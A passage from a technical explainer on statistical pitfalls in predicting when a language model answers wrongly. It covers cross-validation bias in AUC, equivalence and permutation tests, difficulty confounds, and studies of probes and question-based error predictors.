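Regularisation widens the gap between the true and pooled AUC. If it halves the weight of the features, each predictor still ranks its cases in the same order, so the true AUC is still 0.60. But the class shares now count for twice as much relative to the features, and the pooled AUC falls to 0.51. A researcher who obtained 0.52 by pooling folds might therefore have a predictor whose true AUC is about 0.60. The earlier calculation of sampling uncertainty showed that 20 errors would often be too few to detect an AUC of 0.60 even without this bias. The bias makes detection less likely, and collecting more runs of the same questions would not correct it.

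The problem also appears in a real medical dataset of almost the same size. In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes from sex and waist-to-hip ratio in 198 people, 29 of whom had the disease. An increase of 0.10 in the ratio multiplied the odds of diabetes by 1.9, although the estimate was imprecise (95% interval 1.01 to 3.58). Under leave-one-out, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54. Ridge regression, a regularised version, had an AUC of 0.468, which would suggest that it was worse than guessing. The other validation methods they tried, including five-fold cross-validation with averaging, gave similar AUCs for all versions of the regression.

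Their simulations compared each estimate with the AUC on 100,000 new cases. In the worst scenario for ridge regression, leave-one-out underestimated its AUC by an average of 0.274. The bias for ordinary logistic regression in that scenario was about a quarter as large. The squared penalty was almost unbiased, as in the featureless example.

The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong predictor. Many try several strengths of regularisation and keep the one with the best cross-validated AUC. Austin and colleagues tried this on a dataset on side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Leave-one-out gave AUCs of 0 at the strongest settings, where a corrected procedure found some of the best predictors. Choosing by leave-one-out would therefore favour weak regularisation, which can let a predictor fit the noise in a small dataset.

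### Rebalancing the training data

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more answer from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out answer. Each training set then lacks one correct answer and one error, which leaves 179 correct answers and 19 errors, so the featureless predictor outputs 179/198 every time. They call this rebalanced leave-one-out. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same step in 2007, as part of a method that equalises the training sets in any stratified cross-validation by discarding at most one case of each class.

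On random data, rebalancing returned the AUC of logistic regression to about 0.5 at every class balance. Austin and colleagues also compared ordinary leave-one-out with rebalancing on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Some datasets had an AUC of 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, but none fell below 0.4 with rebalancing. The two procedures agreed where the predictor was nearly perfect.

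The size of the correction varied widely. In four reanalyses of published medical predictors, rebalancing raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021, so leave-one-out had lowered these scores only slightly. The true AUC is unknown for these real datasets, so the higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. The case for rebalancing rests mainly on the algebra and on the random data, where the true AUC is known to be 0.5.

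Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling each predictor's scores as a remedy, for instance by subtracting its average score on its own training data. Rescaling worked for logistic regression but made the AUCs of some other methods too high. When a method can output only a few distinct values, subtracting the training average can leak information about the held-out labels into the scores.

### Leave-pair-out validation

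Leave-pair-out validation avoids comparisons between predictors altogether. The researcher holds out one correct answer and one error, trains a predictor on everything else, and checks whether it gives the correct answer the higher score. Repeating this for every possible pair gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{LPO}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{errors}} H\big(f_{-ij}(i) - f_{-ij}(j)\big),$$

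where $f_{-ij}$ is the predictor trained without answers $i$ and $j$, and $H$ is 1 for a positive difference, one half for a tie and 0 for a negative one. Every pair counts, as in a pooled AUC, but the two scores in it always come from the same predictor. The featureless predictor ties every time and gets 0.5.

This approach takes more computing time. The example needs 180 × 20 = 3,600 rounds of training, compared with 200 for leave-one-out. That is trivial for a small classifier but not for one that takes an hour to train.

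Montoya Perez and colleagues tested the method on samples of 30 cases. With ten random features and ridge regression, leave-one-out scores were clearly too low, while leave-pair-out scores were close to 0.5. With 1,000 features, the leave-one-out bias disappeared. A probe trained on thousands of activations may therefore be less prone to this bias than a predictor with ten features, although strong regularisation would make it more prone.

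They also used real data for which they could estimate the true AUC. From 85,876 points in the prostate scans of 20 cancer patients, they repeatedly drew 30 points, predicted which were cancerous, and compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on all the remaining points. With ridge regression, leave-one-out gave AUC estimates that were much too low. Leave-pair-out was almost unbiased, except when one class was very rare. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (2014) reports similar results for two clinical datasets, where leave-one-out was biased but leave-pair-out and ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times were not.

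One drawback of leave-pair-out is that it produces pairwise results instead of a ranked list. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by also comparing pairs from the same class, treating each pair as a match in a tournament, and ranking cases by their number of wins.

### Pooled and within-fold scores in an eye-tracking study

*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, November 2026) shows how much the method of combining folds matters. Mozaffari and Nadi trained classifiers on scanpaths, which record where a person looks, in what order and for how long. One classifier was trained to tell native from non-native readers of English. They kept all of a participant's recordings in the same fold. Their main measure was the within-fold AUC, averaged across folds with more weight on those with more pairs.

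In simulations with no signal, the within-fold AUC averaged 0.50 to 0.51. An earlier set of simulations used pooled AUCs and folds with unequal class shares. In that set, the AUC averaged 0.49 to 0.50 when each participant contributed recordings of both classes, 0.43 to 0.44 when all of a participant's recordings had the same label, and 0.39 when the classes were also imbalanced. When a participant's recordings all share a label, many recordings with that label enter or leave the training data together. The same happens with the different wordings of a question when the model fails all of them.

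The two sets of simulations differed in both the measure and the folds, so they do not separate the two causes. The real data help separate them. Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the labels in the data from native and non-native readers to remove any signal. The pooled AUC then averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds, but 0.48 to 0.49 when they spread each class evenly over the folds. Most of the bias therefore came from the unbalanced folds.

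With balanced folds, the choice of measure had little effect on the conclusions. Of 116 combinations of classification problem and features, 61 performed significantly better than chance under each measure. Readers of an older study that reports only a pooled AUC should therefore first check how evenly the folds divided the classes.

### Scores below chance within a fold

Small samples can also give scores below chance when every fold is perfectly balanced. Neuroscientists often encounter this when they train classifiers on brain scans. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh, Schönauer and colleagues (2016), in *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, traced these low scores to the features rather than the proportion of each class in the folds.

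Suppose a single feature has almost the same average in two classes, and the researcher uses three folds. The gap between the class averages in the whole dataset is a mixture of the gap in the training data and the gap in the test fold:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{gap}_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{gap}_{\text{test}}.$$

If the overall gap is zero, a test gap of 0.6 implies a training gap of −0.3. The classifier learns that one class has higher values, but in the test fold the other class does. This reversal happens in every fold, so averaging across folds does not remove it.

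In a blog post about the paper, neuroimaging researcher Jo Etzel illustrated this with 12 simulated cases per class and true class averages of 0.1 and −0.1. With four cases of each class held out, the class with the higher average in the training data had the lower average in the test data, and the classifier got only one of the eight held-out cases right.

Averaging the AUC over folds does not prevent this, because the reversal happens within each fold. Unlike distributional bias, however, the effect does not bias the average score. If the features are uninformative, the training data carry no information about the held-out fold, so the fold-averaged AUC is still 0.5 on average over many datasets. Individual scores below chance are common because datasets in which the two classes happen to look nearly identical tend to score lower, while those with a large accidental gap between the classes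 tend to score higher.

Etzel therefore reads a score somewhat below chance as a sign of low statistical power, not as evidence that the classifier has learned something in reverse. Where chance is 50%, Etzel suspects a mistake, such as mislabelled data or badly constructed folds, if accuracy is below about 45%. In a small study, though, even a very low score can be luck. In the eye-tracking study, which had 65 participants, one feature set had a within-fold AUC of 0.26 for telling expert programmers from novices, but one score that low is not surprising among 116 combinations.

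### When averaging is worse than pooling

Averaging AUC across folds requires both classes in every fold. If the researcher in the example used ten random folds, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one contained no errors, leaving its AUC undefined. Forman and Scholz warn that some software then stops, some skips the fold and some records a zero without warning. A single zero among ten folds would reduce an average of 0.60 to 0.54, a distortion as misleading as the bias that averaging is meant to avoid.

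Averaging scores across folds can also be less precise than pooling, because it discards the pairs that span two folds. Parker and colleagues expect pooling to have lower variance, but they expect the difference to be noticeable only when there are few folds or few cases in each. The loss of precision is negligible in the 200-question example, but it matters more when a fold contains only a few answers of either class.

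Pooling is also the right choice when it matters whether scores from different predictors are comparable. Several hospitals might each train a correctness predictor on their own records and send their most doubtful answers to one shared reviewer. The reviewer needs a given score to mean the same thing at every hospital, and a fold average would not show whether it does.

If each of the five folds has exactly 36 correct answers and 4 errors, distributional bias cannot explain an AUC of 0.52, whether the researcher pools the predictions from all folds or averages the folds' AUCs. Distributional bias could explain that score if the researcher used leave-one-out cross-validation instead.

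## When a score near chance is evidence that no signal exists

A score near chance is good evidence against a signal only if the test would probably have found that signal. Suppose the researcher has divided the questions evenly, so scoring bias doesn't explain the AUC of 0.52. With 20 errors, the score has a standard error of 0.068, so the predictor may still have no skill or a modest amount.

### What a non-significant result is worth

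With 20 errors, an AUC has to exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from 0.5. The researcher's score is lower, but this does not show that the errors are unpredictable. A conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered taking a non-significant result as evidence of no effect to be a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important.

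Yet a failed search can be strong evidence. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there is no car, though not that there is no mosquito. A principle called the law of likelihood makes this precise. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a non-significant result, the ratio in favour of "no skill" is

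$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\text{power}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a predictor without skill gets a significant score, usually 5%, and power is the chance that a predictor with some particular true AUC does.

With 20 errors among 200 answers, a test at $\alpha = 0.05$ has about 31% power to detect a true AUC of 0.60. A non-significant result has probability 0.95 if there is no skill and 0.69 if the AUC is 0.60, so it favours "no skill" by 1.4 to 1. With 200 errors among 2,000 answers, the power is above 99% and the ratio is more than 200 to 1. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever power exceeds $\alpha$, so a non-significant result is nearly always some evidence that no signal exists, though it may be too weak to matter.

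Repeating a small study doesn't help much if researchers only count non-significant results. Several large replication projects counted a replication as successful when the original and the repeat were both non-significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, object that small enough samples can almost always produce this outcome. If the true AUC is 0.60, two independent 200-question tests will both give non-significant results nearly half the time.

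### Ruling out an AUC that would matter

The first step in an equivalence test is to choose the smallest effect that would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends doing this in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who sees that the interval ends at 0.63 could choose 0.65 as the smallest AUC that matters, which guarantees the conclusion that any signal is too small to matter.

Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, apply the method to the AUC. If the smallest AUC of interest is 0.60, the matching limit below chance is 0.40. The researcher calculates a 90% interval around the observed AUC and concludes that any signal is negligible if the whole interval lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% error rate.

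| Data | AUC | 90% interval | Excludes 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors in 200 answers | 0.52 | 0.41–0.63 | No |
| 200 errors in 2,000 answers | 0.52 | 0.48–0.56 | Yes |

The smaller study could not have passed this test with any score near chance, because its interval is about 0.22 wide and the limits are only 0.20 apart. If only the upper limit mattered, it could pass with an AUC below 0.49, but a predictor without skill scores that low only about 43% of the time. If a tenth of the answers are wrong and the predictor has no skill, a study needs about 570 questions (57 errors) for an 80% chance of excluding 0.60. If the predictor's true AUC is 0.53, the study needs about 1,170 questions.

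A trivial signal therefore makes it harder to show that no larger signal exists. Riesthuis and colleagues also find this in a hypothetical memory experiment, in which 100 people who have drunk alcohol each judge two words they studied and two new ones. The chance of passing the equivalence test is 93% if the participants' true AUC is 0.50 and 80% if it is 0.53.

The intervals in the table leave out the extra uncertainty from cross-validation. If cross-validation widened them by a factor of 10/7, as it did the accuracy margins in Varoquaux's simulations, the larger study's interval would run from 0.47 to 0.57 and still exclude 0.60. The smaller study's interval would run from 0.36 to 0.68, which includes 0.60.

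The smallest AUC that matters depends on how it will be used. Riesthuis and colleagues reject universal benchmarks and suggest that an interviewing technique that requires expensive training might need an AUC of 0.80 to be worth adopting, while 0.60 might be enough for a simple instruction to witnesses. With typical bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.60 would let a reviewer who checks the 20 most suspicious of 200 answers find about three errors instead of the two expected by chance. A clinic might reasonably ignore so small a gain, but anyone who claims that the errors have no pattern at all needs to rule out AUCs much closer to 0.5. Ruling out 0.55 takes about four times as many questions as ruling out 0.60.

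Even passing an equivalence test shows only that one predictor, trained on a certain amount of data, scores close to chance. In the 2,000-question version, the predictor has 160 errors to learn from in each training round instead of 16, so its score of 0.52 is also better evidence about how well the features can predict errors.

### Comparing two possible AUCs

Halsey separates methods that test for the absence of a meaningful effect, such as equivalence tests, from methods that test for the absence of any effect, such as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio uses the score itself, and not merely whether it was significant. Suppose the observed AUC $\hat A$ varies around the true AUC in a bell curve with standard error $s$. The evidence for a true AUC of 0.5 over a rival value $A_1$ is then

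$$\text{LR} = \exp\left(\frac{(\hat A - A_1)^2 - (\hat A - 0.5)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

For the 200-question study and a rival AUC of 0.65, the exponent is $(0.13^2 - 0.02^2)/(2 \times 0.068^2) = 1.78$, which gives a ratio of about 6. The table shows how strongly an observed AUC of 0.52 favours a true AUC of 0.5 over three rival values.

| Rival true AUC | 20 errors in 200 | 200 errors in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
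| 0.55 | 1.06 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.9 to 1 | About 650 to 1 |
| 0.65 | 6 to 1 | More than 10 million to 1 |

If 0.5 and 0.65 seemed equally likely before the smaller study, 0.5 should have a probability of about 86% after it. If the alternative is 0.55, the probability of 0.5 rises only from 50% to 51%. So the smaller study is moderate evidence against a fairly strong predictor and almost no evidence against a weak one.

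The larger study nearly rules out a true AUC of 0.60 but barely distinguishes 0.5 from 0.55. Its result supports 0.52 over 0.5 by about 1.5 to 1, because the observed value always has the most support. A study that finds an AUC of 0.52 therefore cannot show that the true AUC is exactly 0.5.

A Bayes factor compares an AUC of 0.5 with a range of alternatives by averaging their likelihoods, so the result depends on the range chosen. If every true AUC from 0.5 to 0.7 is equally plausible beforehand, the 200-question result favours 0.5 by about 1.8 to 1. If the range extends to 1, the ratio rises to about 4.6 to 1, because the average includes many high values that fit the data badly. A researcher can therefore make the evidence for "no signal" look stronger by choosing a range that includes implausibly high AUCs.

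### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the formulas with a direct measurement of how the procedure behaves when there is no signal. For the 200-question example, it works as follows:

1. Run the full procedure on the real data and record the AUC, here 0.52.
2. Shuffle the 200 correctness labels among the questions and leave the features where they are. There are still 180 correct answers and 20 errors, but any link between features and labels is now accidental.
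3. Run the full procedure again on the shuffled data. This includes making the folds, choosing the predictor's settings, training and combining the scores.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the rerun, say 1,000 times.
5. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. If there are $k$ of them among $B$ shuffles, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

If about 380 of the 1,000 shuffled runs reach 0.52, the p-value is about 0.38. The test then fails to reject "no skill", but this is evidence that no signal exists only if the test had enough power to detect one.

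Valente, Castellanos and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA*, tested several permutation strategies in simulations of brain-scan analysis. Only rerunning the entire cross-validation on every shuffled dataset was statistically valid. Keeping the original scores in step 3 and shuffling only the labels used to evaluate them would save time, but it leaves out the variation that comes from training because the model is never retrained.

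Rerunning everything also accounts for procedures that push scores below chance. If leave-one-out cross-validation gives useless features an average AUC of 0.23, the shuffled runs will also average about 0.23. A real score of 0.52 would then be far above most of them, which would be evidence of a signal.

Training a probe once on shuffled labels is not enough to establish its chance level. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), Kirin used probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, a task on which random picks succeed 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, which is 12 points above random picking but only 6 points above its own shuffled control. Because each probe had only one shuffled control, we can't tell whether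 6 points is more than the usual variation between shuffles.

A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best score should also do so for each shuffle of the labels. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that a classifier should do no better than 50%. Nearly 50 standard analysis pipelines scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions, but some scored as high as 71% on subsets of four sessions.

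Testing whether a classifier beats chance can be a weak way to look for a signal. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, simulated pairs of groups that differed. Tests based on classification accuracy detected the difference less often than statistical tests that compared the groups' features directly. Likely causes include inefficient use of the data and the fact that accuracy changes in steps. AUC changes in smaller steps, but cross-validation still trains on only part of the data. If the question is whether the features have any connection with the errors, directly comparing the features of right and wrong answers may therefore reveal one that a classifier missed.

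### What to shuffle, and the problem of difficulty

Shuffling labels among all the questions tests whether the features have any link with correctness. One possible link is question difficulty. Difficulty is a good signal for forecasting errors from the questions, but it is a confounder when the researcher wants to know whether a predictor has detected something about a particular answer or the reasoning behind it.

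Suppose a model answers two questions four times each, getting three answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard question. A predictor gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one. There are 16 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the predictor ranks nine pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly, and ties on six. Its AUC is 0.75, even though it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

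Shuffling the labels among all eight answers gives an average AUC of 0.5, so the real score of 0.75 looks like skill. Shuffling them only within each question leaves three right answers on the easy question and one on the hard question, and the AUC is 0.75 every time, so the real score is exactly what this null hypothesis predicts.

| Labels shuffled | Null hypothesis | What could produce a high score |
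|---|---|---|
| Among all questions | The features have no link with correctness | Anything, including difficulty |
| Within each topic or template | No link beyond differences between topics or templates | Differences between similar questions, or between answers |
| Within each question | No link beyond differences between questions | Differences between answers to one question |

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) used the within-question version. Pinocchio is a small language model fine-tuned on 32,419 answers from seven larger models to predict whether an answer is correct. Its input is the question, the answer and the name of the model that answered. Its AUC on 1,953 held-out answers was 0.863, but part of that could come from recognising hard questions.

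To remove that possibility, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions on which some of the models were right and others wrong. The average AUC within a question was 0.726. They then shuffled the labels within each question while keeping Pinocchio's scores fixed. The pooled AUC was 0.742 on the real labels, higher than in any shuffle. Keeping the scores fixed was legitimate because Pinocchio had trained on other questions and not on the labels being shuffled.

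Even with the question held fixed, Pinocchio might have ranked answers by the name of the model, since some models are right more often than others. To test this, Hayes and colleagues attached each answer to the names of the other models and scored it again. Pinocchio still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.705, which is good evidence that it uses the answers themselves. But the gap between 0.863 and 0.726 is an imperfect measure of how much difficulty contributes, because questions on which models disagree may also be unusually hard to judge.

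### Near-chance scores within templates

*LPDS* removes difficulty at the level of the template. Each template produces 1,000 versions of a problem with different names and numbers. The study averages the separate AUCs of the templates, with weights proportional to the number of right–wrong pairs:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_j n_0^{(j)} n_1^{(j)}\,\text{AUC}^{(j)}}{\sum_j n_0^{(j)} n_1^{(j)}}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, measures of the model's surprise or uncertainty over the problem text scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on three datasets. Scores were 0.74 to 0.80 for a measure that compared the model's activations during an answer with its activations during correct answers to problems from the same template.

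The low scores are much better evidence than the 0.52 from 200 questions, because each dataset contained 100,000 problems. That is enough to bring the standard error well below 0.01 and exclude an AUC of 0.60. Run-to-run variation is also unlikely to explain the low scores, because the model always chose its most probable next word. The high scores show that the labels were not too noisy to predict. These measures of the problem's text are therefore of little use for ranking versions of the same problem. The errors clearly had a regularity, since the activations predicted them.

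### A signal that followed the timing of the answer

Kirin's study shows how a signal can remain after controlling for difficulty and still have a mundane explanation. Kirin gave logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each word. Kirin then trained a probe on the model's activations during the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the words it had written.

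Difficulty was the obvious rival explanation, so Kirin tested it on 1,164 new questions. Simple facts about each question, such as the number of steps in the proof, combined with the model's confidence to give an AUC of 0.681. The probe alone scored 0.683. Adding the probe to the simple facts and confidence raised their AUC by 0.053 to 0.734, with a 95% interval for the improvement of −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin calls this result "unresolved", meaning that the interval is too wide to show an effect or rule one out.

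The comparison within questions was clearer. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty could not explain this. But Kirin then checked when each answer reached its conclusion in all 237 such pairs. The probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, and 52% otherwise. A simple classifier using only the words in the first 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. The signal may therefore come largely from visible signs that the model is rushing to a wrong answer.

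Kirin ran the timing check after seeing the main result, so the check needs repeating on new data. The 52% also comes from only 52 pairs, which gives it a standard error of at least 0.069, about the same as in the 200-question example. A score that uncertain doesn't show that the probe has no skill when the right answer comes first.

Kirin treats two other near-chance results as unresolved, and notes that an unresolved result does not show that the signal is absent. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 within-question pairs correctly, with an interval of 45% to 61%. For another version of the model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval of 46% to 67%.

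Within-question tests are also limited to questions that the model answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. If a model fails the same tenth of its questions on every run, the test excludes those errors. A near-chance score within questions can therefore occur even when it is easy to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

### Planting a known pattern

Unlike shuffled labels, which contain no signal, a positive control shows what a procedure does when there is a signal to find. For this control, the researcher keeps the 200 questions and their features, replaces the real labels with labels that follow a known rule, and runs the whole procedure.

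For instance, the researcher might place 16 of the 20 errors at random among the 100 longest questions and the other four among the rest. A predictor given this rule would have an AUC of 0.67. The real predictor has to learn the rule from the 16 errors in each training round, possibly among many irrelevant features, so it will usually score lower. Repeating this with several hundred random placements shows how often the procedure finds the planted pattern.

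That share is the power in the earlier ratio, measured with the researcher's own features and predictor. If the procedure finds the pattern in 80% of runs, a non-significant result on the real labels favours "no skill" over a pattern of this kind by nearly 5 to 1. If it finds the pattern in only 15% of runs, the ratio is 1.1 to 1, and the real result is almost no evidence either way.

The kind of rule planted matters as much as its strength. A predictor that adds up weighted features may find a planted effect of length but miss a rule that depends on how two features combine. Planting each rule in turn shows which kinds of pattern a near-chance score is evidence against. The researcher should also insert the planted labels in the original results file, before any other processing. If a later step then matches labels to the wrong questions, the planted pattern will disappear too, which reveals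 the mistake.

A dataset with a known signal can serve a similar purpose. Hayes and colleagues tested methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign of error. On hard benchmarks, these methods stayed near chance for Llama 3.1 8B, even with more samples. The same code worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to hard reasoning. This control makes a programming error an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence that the methods would have detected a signal in the hard tasks, because those tasks also have longer answers, which are harder to compare. Planting disagreements among long answers would test directly whether the methods can detect them.

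Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio on single steps of a model's reasoning, where its AUC was 0.53. They take this as evidence that its signal concerns whole answers rather than steps. But a predictor trained on whole answers may handle isolated steps badly, whatever information the steps contain. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a version on steps with deliberately inserted mistakes and check whether it finds such mistakes in new solutions.

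## Error patterns that some predictors miss and others find

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) worked out almost completely which inputs a set of small neural networks fails on in an arithmetic task. A few rules govern the errors. These rules depend on a property of the input that is hidden in most ways of writing it, so a simple correctness predictor could easily have missed them.

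### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, add 1 and halve the result. The networks had to perform a "long step": apply the odd rule until the number becomes even, then keep halving until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13, so the answer is 13. If the odd rule applies $k$ times and is followed by $k'$ further halvings, the answer is

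$$\kappa(n) = \frac{\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{k}(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 7, $k$ is 3 and $k'$ is 1. In general, $k$ is the number of 1s at the end of $n$ in binary, and the last $k + k' + 1$ binary digits determine $k'$. The arithmetic is easy once $k$ and $k'$ are known.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each one read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. After about 300 million examples, accuracy on 100,000 test numbers ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Sorting the test numbers by their binary endings revealed the pattern. Every network got almost all numbers with certain endings right and fewer than 1% of the rest. The base-27 network had learned seven endings:

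| Binary ending of the number | $k$ | $k'$ | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 10011 | 2 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 00101 | 1 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 101111 | 4 | 1 | 3.1% |

The shares add up to 71.9%, and the network's accuracy was 71.4%. A correctness predictor that checked only whether a number had one of these endings would have an AUC of about 0.99.

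### Why the digits hide the pattern

In base 32, the last digit of a number gives its last five binary digits. In base 27, the binary ending depends on all the digits. Even if every base-27 digit of an odd number except the last is known, each of the endings 001, 011, 101 and 111 has a probability between 21% and 31%. Knowing only the last digit is no more helpful. This resembles the earlier example of ten yes/no features that are informative only together. A predictor that gave each base-27 digit a weight and added up the weights would learn almost nothing, and its results would make the errors look random.

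A more powerful predictor might fail too. In a separate experiment, Charton and Narayanan trained the same kind of network on an apparently easier task, outputting only $k$ and $k'$. In odd bases, the networks answered $k = 1$ and $k' = 1$ for every number, which is right 25% of the time. They suspect that training got stuck on this guess because small changes to it brought no improvement. A researcher using such a network to look for the pattern behind the errors would probably have found none, even with plenty of data and every digit available.

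### Rules for the wrong answers

The wrong answers also follow rules. If a network has learned $k$ for a number but $k'$ is longer than any it has learned for that $k$, it applies the odd rule the right number of times and then halves too few times. For 53, the correct sequence is 80, 40, 20, 10, 5. The base-27 network has learned at most three halvings when $k$ is 1, so by this rule it answers 10. If $k$ is too long, a network usually answers as if $k$ were the longest it has learned and $k'$ were 1.

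The first of these rules holds only approximately in most even bases. Correct answers are always odd, and networks in even bases have learned to end their answers with an odd digit, so their answers are off by a small amount.

Together with the learned endings, these rules account for over 99% of answers when $k$ is within the learned range and 85 to 95% when it is not. Charton and Narayanan say in one place that about 90% of errors are explained, and in another they give an average of 97%.

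They could find these rules because the task has exact answers and a well-developed theory. Few sets of questions for language models have either, so the study proves that errors can hide a simple pattern but not how often they do. Nobody knows how the odd-base networks detect binary endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks to convert numbers between bases, nearly all of them failed unless one base was a multiple of the other.

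A researcher could have predicted most of the errors from another network's results, even without the theory. The base-15 and base-17 networks were both right on 80,997 of the same 100,000 numbers and both wrong on 16,955, so using one network's correctness labels to predict the other's gives an AUC of about 0.97. Hayes and colleagues' Pinocchio and the predictors in *Generalized Correctness Models* also learn from the past results of several models, in their case general-purpose language models.

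### Predicting from the question's text

The most obvious features for predicting a language model's errors come from the question's text. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 11,383 questions. It turned the questions into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of word sequences to modern embeddings, and trained three classifiers on each. Most of the 492 pairs of model and predictor had an AUC slightly above or below 0.5 on held-out questions, and a few had one near 0.7.

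The higher scores all came from predictors of accurate models. The most powerful embeddings gave the best forecasts for these models, but for weak models they did worse than word counts, apparently because the classifiers had fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that weak models are intrinsically hard to predict. This is plausible, since a model that mostly guesses gets some questions right by luck, and nothing in the text would reveal which ones. But overfitting also depends on the classifier and the amount of data, so it is weak evidence that the difficulty is intrinsic to the models.

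Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst forecasts that one of the best predictors made about GPT-4o. The five wrong answers it had been most confident would be right were to short questions, many of them apparently easy. The five correct answers it had rated least likely to be right were to very long questions, many about law or engineering. The researchers consider these forecasts reasonable and attribute the surprises to GPT-4o. The predictor may instead have relied on length and subject because its features did not capture what made the short questions hard.

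They then applied the predictors to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks not used in training. The forecasts were worse, especially the probabilities.

### Rating what a question demands

Other features are ratings of the same text. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. The scales cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge, as well as properties such as how unusual the question is. Most ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth feature measures how hard the answer is to guess.

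For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained three predictors on the same correctness labels. One used the 19 ratings and another used averaged word embeddings, both with a random forest. The third was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. They tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives the average AUC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

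| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The first two rows use the same kind of classifier on the same labels, so the difference between them comes from the features. The difference is small on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks the ratings give a useful forecast while the embeddings do no better than chance. The gap was larger still for GPT-4o, with an AUC of 0.826 from the ratings and 0.398 from the embeddings. A researcher who had tried only embeddings might have concluded that GPT-4o's errors had no pattern that carried over to new benchmarks.

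The comparison with the full text shows the difference between having information and being able to use it. The fine-tuned model had the full text of each question and took 300 hours to train for each model it forecast, yet it transferred less well than a random forest that trained on the ratings in four seconds. The ratings already contained much of the interpretation of the question, and V-information measures this kind of gain in usable information.

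An AUC of 0.398 is suspiciously far below chance. Using whole benchmarks as folds makes the folds very unequal, so distributional bias may partly explain this result if the AUC pools scores from several folds. The same bias would also lower the AUC of the ratings, so it would not explain why the ratings succeeded.

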